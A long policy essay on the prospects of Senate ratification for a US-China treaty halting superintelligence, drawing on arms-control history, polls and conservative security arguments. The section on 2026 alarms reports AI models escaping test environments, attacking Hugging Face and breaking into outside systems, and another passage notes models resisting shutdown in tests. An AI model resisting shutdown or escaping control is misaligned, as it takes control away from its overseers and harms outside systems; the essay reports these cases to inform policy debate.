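Reagan, like Trump, had lost the Senate in his second midterm elections, and Democrats added the main condition to the INF Treaty. Reagan's officials had earlier reinterpreted the 1972 ABM Treaty to allow more testing of missile defences than the Senate had been told it allowed. The Democrats' condition, which passed 72 to 27, therefore required future presidents to read the INF Treaty as the administration had explained it to the Senate. In May 1988 senators also held up the treaty until the two governments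 had settled disagreements over inspections. The Senate approved it 93 to 5 on 27 May, two days before Reagan's summit in Moscow. Jesse Helms and three other Republicans voted no, as did Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat.

A loud conservative campaign against the treaty changed few Republican votes, which seems to be strong evidence that a hawkish president has an advantage. But the treaty was also easy to defend on its merits, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A Democratic president might have won comfortably with the same text, though perhaps only a hawk could have obtained it, by refusing weaker offers for six years.

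Gorbachev's reputation helped as well. By December 1987 twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, Goldfien reports. Goldfien argues that hawks are best placed to end rivalries in democracies, where voters need convincing, while doves are best placed in autocracies, where leaders don't need to ask voters. A hawkish president and a dovish autocrat can therefore be useful to each other. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer successor. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Xi has increased China's military pressure on Taiwan, so American senators would find it hard to see him as another Gorbachev.

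### Does Trump count as a hawk on China?

Before Trump met North Korea's Kim Jong Un in June 2018, scholars disagreed about whether he had the hawk's advantage. Mattes and Weeks (2018) thought he probably did, because he had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Kreps and colleagues doubted it in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* (2018), writing that a hawk has to be moderate enough to make concessions and that many Democratic voters would dislike any deal Trump made. Even the killing of Osama bin Laden raised Obama's approval for only a few weeks. The Singapore meeting produced a vague statement, and the talks broke down in Hanoi in February 2019, so Trump never had to win approval for a binding agreement.

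His record on China has changed since then. He began a tariff war in 2018 and raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025. But after his summits with Xi and his approval of chip sales, Democrats accuse him of giving in to China. Suppose voters in the earlier example think he would still sign 90 per cent of good deals, but also half of the bad ones, because he wants crop sales and a televised triumph. He would sign 45 good deals and 25 bad ones, so a signed deal would have a 64 per cent chance of being good, barely higher than the dove's 62.5 per cent.

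Trump would more clearly be acting against type on AI itself. A halt could be a bad deal because China would cheat, or because the danger did not justify stopping. His signature would be little evidence that China would comply. But he has called the threat a hoax and refused to slow the industry down, so if he agreed to a halt, people who doubt the danger would have some reason to reconsider, though many would first look for another motive.

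Party loyalty might matter more than either reputation. If Republicans supported Trump's treaty at the rate they supported Reagan's, 91 per cent, he would get 40 of the 44 in the new Senate and need only 27 of the 56 Democrats to reach 67 votes. That rate is too optimistic for a halt, because the country would have to give up far more than the 846 missiles it gave up under Reagan's treaty. Republican senators have also been willing to limit Trump's discretion on chip sales. But he could lose half of those 40 Republicans and still win with 47 Democrats.

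### A Democrat, or a hawkish successor

A Democrat elected in 2028 would start from a worse position. Even if a treaty won the same share of Republicans as New START did, about a third, that would be 14 votes in a Senate like that of 2027, and the president would need 53 of the 56 Democrats. A Democrat who had campaigned on the dangers of AI would look especially dovish, because senators would expect such a president to sign a halt even if China could not be trusted or the danger was not real.

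The model suggests that a president seeking a treaty should find a hawkish Republican with access to the intelligence and offer something in return for an endorsement. Tom Cotton, who co-sponsored the resolution on American primacy in AI, would be very persuasive but perhaps impossible to win over. When Jon Kyl withdrew his support for New START in November 2010, Obama turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, who was less prominent than Kyl but still more conservative than the senator whose vote would decide ratification.

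A Democratic president is not necessarily a dove. In their survey experiment, Mattes and Weeks varied the hypothetical president's party separately from his reputation. A Democrat who had spent years voting for chip controls would have some of a hawk's credibility. Goldfien notes that dovish presidents often appoint hawkish advisers to gain similar credibility. Obama avoided a ratification vote on the Iran deal, but that also left the agreement without Republican support when Trump took office.

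A hawkish Republican successor would be the most convincing signatory. China sanctioned Marco Rubio, for example, in 2020, when he was a senator, for criticizing its human rights record. If such a president accepted Chinese inspectors, other Republicans would find it hard to call the White House naive about Beijing. Chinese leaders might also prefer a partner who could deliver the votes. Mao told Nixon that he liked rightists, and Nixon replied that the right could do what the left only talked about.

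But hawks sign fewer deals. In the example, the hawk accepts 50 out of 100 deals while the dove accepts 80. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a firm enough hawk signs none, because the least the rival will accept is more than the hawk will give. Nixon could go to Beijing because he was ready to accept that Taiwan was part of one China. A president elected in 2028 who had won the Republican nomination by promising to beat China at AI would have to be just as ready to give up the race, and would face voters again in 2032.

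## Can a halt be presented as American security rather than cooperation with China?

A hawkish president would need hawkish reasons to sign a halt, and some conservatives already offer one. They argue that an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten Americans whether an American or a Chinese company built it, so the United States should give up its project in return for China giving up its own. On this view, a halt removes a threat from abroad, and a senator can vote for it without liking or trusting the Chinese government.

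### Two races with China

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made this case to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. Beall (2025) told members that the United States was in two races with China. He wanted the country to win the race for commercial and military advantage through deregulation, faster military adoption and better protection of American technology. The race to superintelligence, he said, "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested talks with Beijing on superintelligence alone and thought that, with proper verification, "maybe there could be a deal".

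Beall's distinction lets a member of Congress support both chip controls and a halt without contradiction. The distinction is harder to write into a treaty, because companies compete commercially with the same general-purpose models that might lead to superintelligence. The training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also stop the next generation of those products. A higher limit would interfere less with commerce but leave a smaller margin of safety.

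Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, took up the distinction a month later in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), which appeals to Trump's wish to be known as a dealmaker. Under his proposal, countries would compete over narrow AI, such as systems for discovering drugs or flying drones, but none would build superintelligence. Trump could threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the ban. The incentive Hausenloy describes as a "carrot" is only that Chinese academics and officials already worry about AI, so he offers Beijing nothing it does not already have.

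Patrick Dugan, another independent researcher, warned conservatives in 2026 that a bargain with China was coming and that Republicans should write it before Democrats did. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy*, he predicted that Democrats would agree to caps and criminal penalties that led to "worldwide Chinese-style surveillance". His Republican version would keep the best AI classified and below superintelligence, treat decentralised AI as a constitutional right, and enforce the treaty by threatening war. Those terms might win over more conservatives than the draft by Scher and colleagues, but inspectors would find secret projects and scattered developers the hardest to check.

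### Who supports a ban on the right

In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists other signatories, including Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

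These signatories would help a Republican senator answer accusations of being soft on China. But they did not mention China or a treaty. Bannon is one of Beijing's fiercest American critics, and he could want a ban and still oppose Chinese inspectors.

Some conservatives have asked for an agreement with China. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong one with Xi at their September 2026 summit. *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended a much narrower deal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. It argued that the United States could enforce agreements "without blind trust through technical means of verification".

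Supporters could present a halt as American security by borrowing Reagan's phrase "trust, but verify". The phrase reassured conservatives about the INF Treaty because the treaty gave Americans the right to inspect Soviet sites. Supporters of a halt would have to persuade senators that inspectors can check computation as reliably as they once checked missiles.

Bernie Sanders instead appeals for international cooperation against a shared danger. He and Bannon appeared at the same AI summit in Washington on 15 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is responding too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*). A treaty with China would need much broader agreement than that.

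Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, tries to combine the two appeals. In *Ahead of Beijing*, he writes that working with China on risks neither country can manage alone is "a strategic choice" rather than a concession.

Opponents of limits also appeal to security. In September 2026 Trump called criticism of AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that only helps China, as Weiss (2026) reported on the conservative site RedState.

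### How much does wording matter?

No published experiment seems to have described the same halt treaty to some Americans as national security and to others as cooperation with China. The closest is GovAI's 2019 survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China, that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or that people should use AI for the good of all humanity.

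Only the article about the risk of war clearly changed opinions. It caused a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity had little effect. Each article quoted a different person, so the results may partly reflect who was quoted. The respondents answered in June 2018 and knew much less about AI than voters do now.

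More recent polls compare different proposals rather than different wordings of one proposal. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The table shows the percentage in each party who supported each proposal.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72 | 72 |
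| Government tests for national security | 56 | 65 |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61 | 72 |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55 | 49 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84 | 83 |

The national security item was more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, but both parties preferred the plain safety item. Security language may therefore narrow a proposal's support. But the items differ in substance as well as wording, and because the survey included only about 340 Republicans, gaps of a few points could be chance.

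The answers depended far more on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. Opponents of a halt could therefore reduce support for it more by proposing moderate rules than by arguing for no regulation.

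Mentioning China changes the answers too. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were less keen on regulation. "Stricter rules" probably sounds milder than slowing down, which may explain the difference between the two polls.

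A halt that bound both countries would avoid this choice, if voters believed China had really stopped. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The groups were small, but they included the kind of voter the security argument is meant to reach.

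Evidence from other subjects suggests two cautions. In May 1982 a *New York Times*/CBS News poll found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but most opposed it if the Soviet Union could cheat without detection. In 2012 Teresa Myers and colleagues published an experiment in which Americans read about climate change as an environmental, public health or national security problem. The national security version seemed to anger people who already doubted climate change. Senators who consider superintelligence a fantasy might react the same way to a security case for a halt.

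Moral language may win more agreement from voters than talk of a race. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026), voters rated quotations without knowing who had said them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, 44 per cent with Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 35 per cent with David Sacks that the government should help American companies win. However, the pope's statement is easy to accept because agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

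### Would China cheat while America complied?

Opponents also make a security argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that its own companies did not. They also think that China, which is behind in the best models and chips, wants limits to slow the United States while it catches up.

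Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could find much. They argue that missiles can be counted, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any visible change. They see proprietary models as a further barrier to inspection. Past treaties give them little confidence, since Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious punishment and Soviet leaders repeatedly broke arms agreements. They would instead deny China chips, software and skilled people, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

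Supporters of a halt accept part of this argument. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), published during the May summit, agrees that Beijing can't be trusted, but argues that the SALT talks required only a shared belief that having no agreement was more dangerous than having an imperfect one. Scher and colleagues likewise make verification central because the parties distrust each other. Their draft limits training, which uses many chips for a long time, so the objection about what a finished model does has less force against it.

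Past compliance with arms treaties has also depended on inspections. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Russia violated the INF Treaty after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

The alternative, denying chips to China, has the same weakness as the treaty, because both depend on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg describe chip smuggling and Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through cloud services. The advantage of denial is that the United States does not need China's consent to refuse a sale. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on key technologies will last only five to ten years, so denial would delay a Chinese superintelligence rather than prevent one. It would also do nothing about an American system that escaped control, even though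 they acknowledge that AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

How much cheating the United States could tolerate depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose an uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −100 to Americans, one controlled by China −50, one controlled by the United States +20, and no superintelligence 0. Suppose also that without a halt someone will build it, and that the United States has a three-in-four chance of building it first.

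| Chance that superintelligence escapes control | Value of racing | A halt is better if the chance of successful Chinese cheating is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.45 | No level; racing beats even a perfect halt |
| 10% | −7.75 | 14% |
| 30% | −28.25 | 43% |

In the middle row, racing is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 50), or −7.75. A halt on which China successfully cheated would be worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−50), or −55. A halt therefore has the higher expected value as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 7.75 ÷ 55, about 14 per cent.

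The numbers are invented, and a hawk could choose others. If denying chips made an American victory certain, racing would be worth +8 in the middle row, which is better than any halt. At a 30 per cent risk, a halt would still be better if the chance of cheating were below about 25 per cent. A senator who thinks superintelligence is probably safe has good reason to reject a treaty that China might break, but one who fears it should accept quite imperfect inspections.

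### Does the argument keep the rivalry alive?

Some people who want limits also object to this approach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians who talk about an arms race with China have sacrificed safeguards at home to win it. A campaign that promotes a halt by stressing the Chinese threat may strengthen the case for racing if the talks fail. In his testimony, Beall asked for immediate deregulation and acceleration but presented a treaty only as a possibility.

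Conservative campaigners also tend to combine AI safety with measures that make a deal harder. In October 2026 Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails, published an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). If the United States kept its chip controls while asking China to stop training, Chinese leaders could suspect a trick to preserve the American lead, just as Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of a trick to erode it.

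The premise that China wants to beat the United States to superintelligence may also be wrong, as Chan's testimony to the House committee implied. China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it does, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Threats can also make people readier to attack. In a small online experiment reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, participants imagined being a president whose advisers unanimously recommended striking China over an AI breakthrough. Of these participants, 38 per cent authorised the strike. After reading the story, however, they put the chance of a robust joint pause in the next 100 years at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among people who had not read it.

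Advocates can reply that a treaty needs Republican votes, which appeals to global cooperation are unlikely to win. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty four years later.

### What would Beijing hear?

Supporters write differently for readers in Asia. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, proposed that Trump and Xi sign a treaty restricting AI only when models came close to posing a global threat. Both countries would control computing power "on equal terms", replacing the limits Washington now imposes alone. Hausenloy's version for American conservatives uses the threat of cyberattacks instead, and Chinese officials can read both versions.

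Statements meant for a domestic audience have damaged a deal before, as Henry Jackson's public forecast of Soviet emigration did in 1974. If a president told a rally that the halt had stopped China from catching up, Xi might find it harder to carry out.

Governments can sometimes accept different descriptions of the same agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, American and Chinese leaders set out their disagreements in separate paragraphs and still promised to improve relations. The White House and Xinhua already use different names for the AI dialogue. But different descriptions would not help with a clause that lets one country attack the other's data centres, so the conservative versions of a halt that rely on force would probably have to change in substance.

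### Safety measures without a treaty

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the same national self-interest but does not seek a treaty. Under "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks at home for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and would treat any that came later as a bonus.

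Officials from the two countries would still meet to compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. The talks would give each government some idea of whether the other understood the danger, without either having to trust the other's promises. Sheehan recognises that people can learn from a good test how to build the ability it measures. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He would not relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopted such measures as a concession would not carry them out properly.

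*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, similarly proposes a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiation and with export controls off the table.

A president could begin all this without 67 senators, and a China hawk could defend it as looking after Americans first. But it would not solve the problem a halt is meant to solve. Each government would make its own models safer while still fearing that the other would get ahead, so neither would have a reason to stop. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, a country acting alone could gain only a little time. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

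## Could an AI crisis change the votes?

A frightening event might persuade Republicans who have not been persuaded by arguments. Some disasters end a long deadlock in Congress within months, but others fill the news for weeks without changing the law.

### What turns a shock into a law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984) with three "streams" that mostly run separately. They are the problems people are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes how a policy can reach the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". The proposal usually has to exist beforehand. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often jumps to another problem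 before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so most windows close unused.

Kingdon called the shocks that can open a window "focusing events". Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined them more precisely as sudden, rare and harmful events that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of the research, adds that their effects vary over time and between fields.

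The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so members already had bills to work from. Nobody disputed where the oil had come from. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, with no votes against the final text in either house.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a primary school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senators had a proposal ready to expand background checks on gun buyers, and about nine in ten Americans supported the idea in polls. It got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the number needed to end debate. Opponents blamed mental illness rather than gun sales, and could point out that the killer used guns his mother had bought legally. The shooting horrified the country, but senators did not agree on its cause. A halt treaty would need 67 votes, 13 more than that proposal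 got.

### From the missile crisis to the test ban

The best precedent for a crisis that led to a treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, just over nine months after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. But the talks were much older than the crisis:

- In May 1955 the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban, at a time when, according to the Arms Control Association, both governments made such offers mainly for propaganda.
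- In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 monitoring stations. The two governments also stopped testing, informally.
- In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, which wrecked negotiations that had seemed close to success. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.
- In August 1962, two months before the crisis, American and British diplomats put forward two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, and the other left underground tests legal and required none.

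Kennedy and Khrushchev therefore already had a full ban and a partial ban to choose from when they sought an agreement after the crisis. They tried the full ban first. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, while Kennedy's negotiators came down from eight or more to seven and would go no lower. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, and in early July Khrushchev said he would accept the partial ban. The negotiators needed only about ten days because most of the work had already been done.

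The crisis may not have been the only cause of the treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the negotiations to public fear of radioactive fallout, and the Nuclear Museum quotes a textbook that calls the ban "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. The treaty's terms support this explanation, since they banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed those that spread little. But people had feared fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, and eight years later there was still no treaty. Fear of fallout seems to explain which tests the treaty banned, while the crisis seems to explain why the two leaders finally agreed to one in 1963.

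Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union remained four or five inspections a year apart in their talks on a nuclear test ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, the part of the ban that needed inspectors. Negotiators of an AI halt could not avoid inspections so easily, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing.

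### When a shock speeds up a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch hurt nobody, but it suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. President Dwight Eisenhower did not consider the satellite itself a threat and tried to calm the public. Within two months, Senate majority leader Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on the country's weakness in missiles. Congress created the space agency NASA in July 1958. It also passed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion into student loans and the teaching of science and languages.

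The window worked much as Kingdon would expect. Most politicians agreed that the United States had fallen behind, and the armed services, scientists and educators all had plans that needed money. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that did not exist. Yet the same shock led Eisenhower to bring a committee of scientists into the White House, and by spring 1958 they were advising him that a test ban would favour the United States. A single event can strengthen the case for both racing and limits, though in this case nearly all the money went to racing.

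AI has already had a shock of this kind. Hawley's decoupling bill followed the release of a DeepSeek model that the investor Marc Andreessen called "AI's Sputnik moment".

### The alarms of 2026

The first alarm of 2026 came in spring, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, the White House spent a month going back and forth over whether to regulate the release of such models, after denouncing that kind of regulation for more than a year. In June Trump signed his order on voluntary testing without going through Congress. The order was modest, but it was a real change of policy.

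The second alarm was about control of AI models. In July OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. In October Anthropic added that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

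These events were sudden, rare and public, but they did little harm. Anthropic called the effects of the October cases minimal. There was also no agreement on the cause. One person could see the break-ins as evidence that developers cannot control their models, while another could blame carelessness with a network cable.

Polls give a rough idea of how the public reacted. Quinnipiac University asked before and after the summer whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026; Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, and *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) gives the latest result. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers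 from 2023 and 2026. Three pollsters asked about the pace of AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports Fox News's January result, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports a May poll for the *Economist*, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute.

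| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | September 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
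| AI is moving too fast (three pollsters) | 59% in January 2026, 71% in May 2026 | 64% in September 2026 |

Only Quinnipiac asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the break-ins, and its figure barely moved. But the question was about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of rogue models without changing their answer. In Pew's polls, concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed at about half of adults since. The last row cannot show a trend, because the wording and samples differ. Answers depend heavily on wording. In early 2026, 41 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, 73 per cent told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about a milder idea, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

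In YouGov's polling, fear of extinction from AI has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and not at all among conservatives. A treaty needs the votes of 11 Republican senators, and growing fear among liberals does the least to win them.

Voters can also fear AI without basing their vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent of all voters expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher, very few would have punished a senator in June for ignoring the risk. The poll came before the break-ins, and data centres later became a large issue in the midterms, so the 6 per cent has probably grown.

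### A hoax and a Security Council meeting

On 14 September Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with six social media posts. He said the AI "hoax" was wilder than "the Global Warming Scam" or the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) notes that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and argues that he was putting a complicated debate into the partisan language his supporters know well.

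That was an attack on the first condition for using a window, agreement that there is a problem. In a survey that began four days later, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump did not create all of that gap, because liberals' fears had been rising for years. He has not persuaded his party that all is well either, since 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly. But if senators come to treat the danger as a partisan issue, as they do climate change, people will already have chosen a side when a later crisis comes.

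France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI on 23 September. Amodei said that AI could endanger humanity, and Altman said that people could lose control of the future. They asked for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents, but neither asked for a halt. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that such worries were "not a reason to pause", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to share open-source models and warned against a technological "clique". The United States could have vetoed any binding resolution.

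The two executives were awkward advocates for a slower pace. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released new models in the week since calling for one.

By December the alarms had led to the testing order, the channel for reporting incidents to Beijing, the accord with six companies and the letter from 17 Democratic senators. Supporters of a domestic ban also had a text, the Sanders–Casar bill (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). No Republican senator had asked for a halt, and no government had limited training. The AI measures closest to becoming law were the three bills on chips for China, which their sponsors had drafted before the summer and so had ready when attention to AI grew. Supporters of a halt had the draft by Scher and colleagues, but nobody had tested the inspections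 it proposed, and few senators had heard of it.

### Three crises and 67 senators

The incidents of 2026 were small, and a crisis with deaths or large economic damage might have a different effect. Much would depend on whom Americans blamed. The table gives a judgement about three cases, based on precedents that are only loosely similar.

| Crisis | Whom Americans would blame | Likely first result | Effect on Republican votes for a halt |
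|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in an American laboratory | The company, and perhaps the president | Domestic safety laws | Some gains, mostly later and partly through industry |
| Accident in a Chinese laboratory | The Chinese government | Demands for information, then a narrow agreement on warnings | Mixed |
| Attack blamed on China | The Chinese government | Retaliation and more military AI | Losses at first, with possible gains if the crisis ends in a settlement |

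An accident at home would come closest to the *Exxon Valdez*. If an American model escaped during testing and shut down hospital computers in several states, Congress would probably turn to the bills Hawley, Blumenthal and Kennedy already have on testing and kill switches, because they need no agreement from Beijing. Those laws might lead to a treaty. In 1986 the American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals supported international limits, partly because they feared domestic rules that foreign competitors would escape. AI companies facing strict American limits would have the same reason to want China bound too. Trump would be the main obstacle, since he has staked his reputation on the danger being a hoax and a domestic disaster would be easy to blame on him.

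Chernobyl offers a precedent for an AI accident in China. After the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, Moscow stayed silent until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation two days later. By September governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on sending help, and the Senate consented to both. Neither convention stopped countries from building reactors. An AI accident could similarly strengthen the new incident channel without leading to limits on training.

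An AI crisis could also turn into an argument about who was to blame, as Covid-19 did. American and Chinese officials still dispute how the pandemic began. Pew found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60 per cent in 2019 to 73 per cent in the summer of 2020. Blumenthal already doubts that China is a trustworthy partner, and a Chinese cover-up would convince him he was right. A senator like Hawley, who fears both AI and China, might conclude either that inspectors in Chinese laboratories are worth having or that no inspection would have caught the accident.

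### Rallying around the flag

An attack would also produce a "rally round the flag" effect. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans approve more of their president after a sudden, dramatic international event that involves the United States directly. Kennedy's approval rose from the low 60s to 74 per cent in Gallup's polls after the missile crisis. Jimmy Carter's nearly doubled, from 32 per cent to about 60, after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in November 1979.

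Carter's popularity didn't help SALT II, which he shelved two months later when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. People who rally behind a president want the enemy resisted. If a cyberattack that American officials traced to China cut off power to Chicago, a president who proposed admitting Chinese inspectors the same month would quickly lose the approval gained from the crisis.

The accusation could also be false. In August 1964 the Johnson administration said that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but within three days Congress had authorised the president to use force, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Investigators would find it even harder to tell whether Chinese officers had ordered an AI system to attack or had lost control of it. Senators would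 see the first as an act of war and the second as the kind of accident a halt is meant to prevent.

The Cuban missile crisis is the counterexample, because Americans blamed Moscow for it and still accepted a treaty with Moscow the next year. But it killed only one American in combat, a pilot over Cuba. It also ended in a settlement that most Americans saw as a victory, and it left both leaders frightened by how close they had come to war. For an AI crisis to lead to a treaty, Trump and Xi would need a similar ending. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who has studied what dovish presidents give up to get treaties, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together.

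Advocates who wait for a crisis also can't count on getting one of the right size. It would have to be bad enough to convince a quarter of Republican senators but mild enough to leave a working government. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, superintelligence that escaped control might leave no time for a treaty.

### A treaty written in a hurry

A crisis could also produce a bad agreement. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate passed it 98 to 1, and many members of Congress had little time to read it. Congress set several of the most contested powers to expire at the end of 2005, which forced a second debate, but then renewed most of them.

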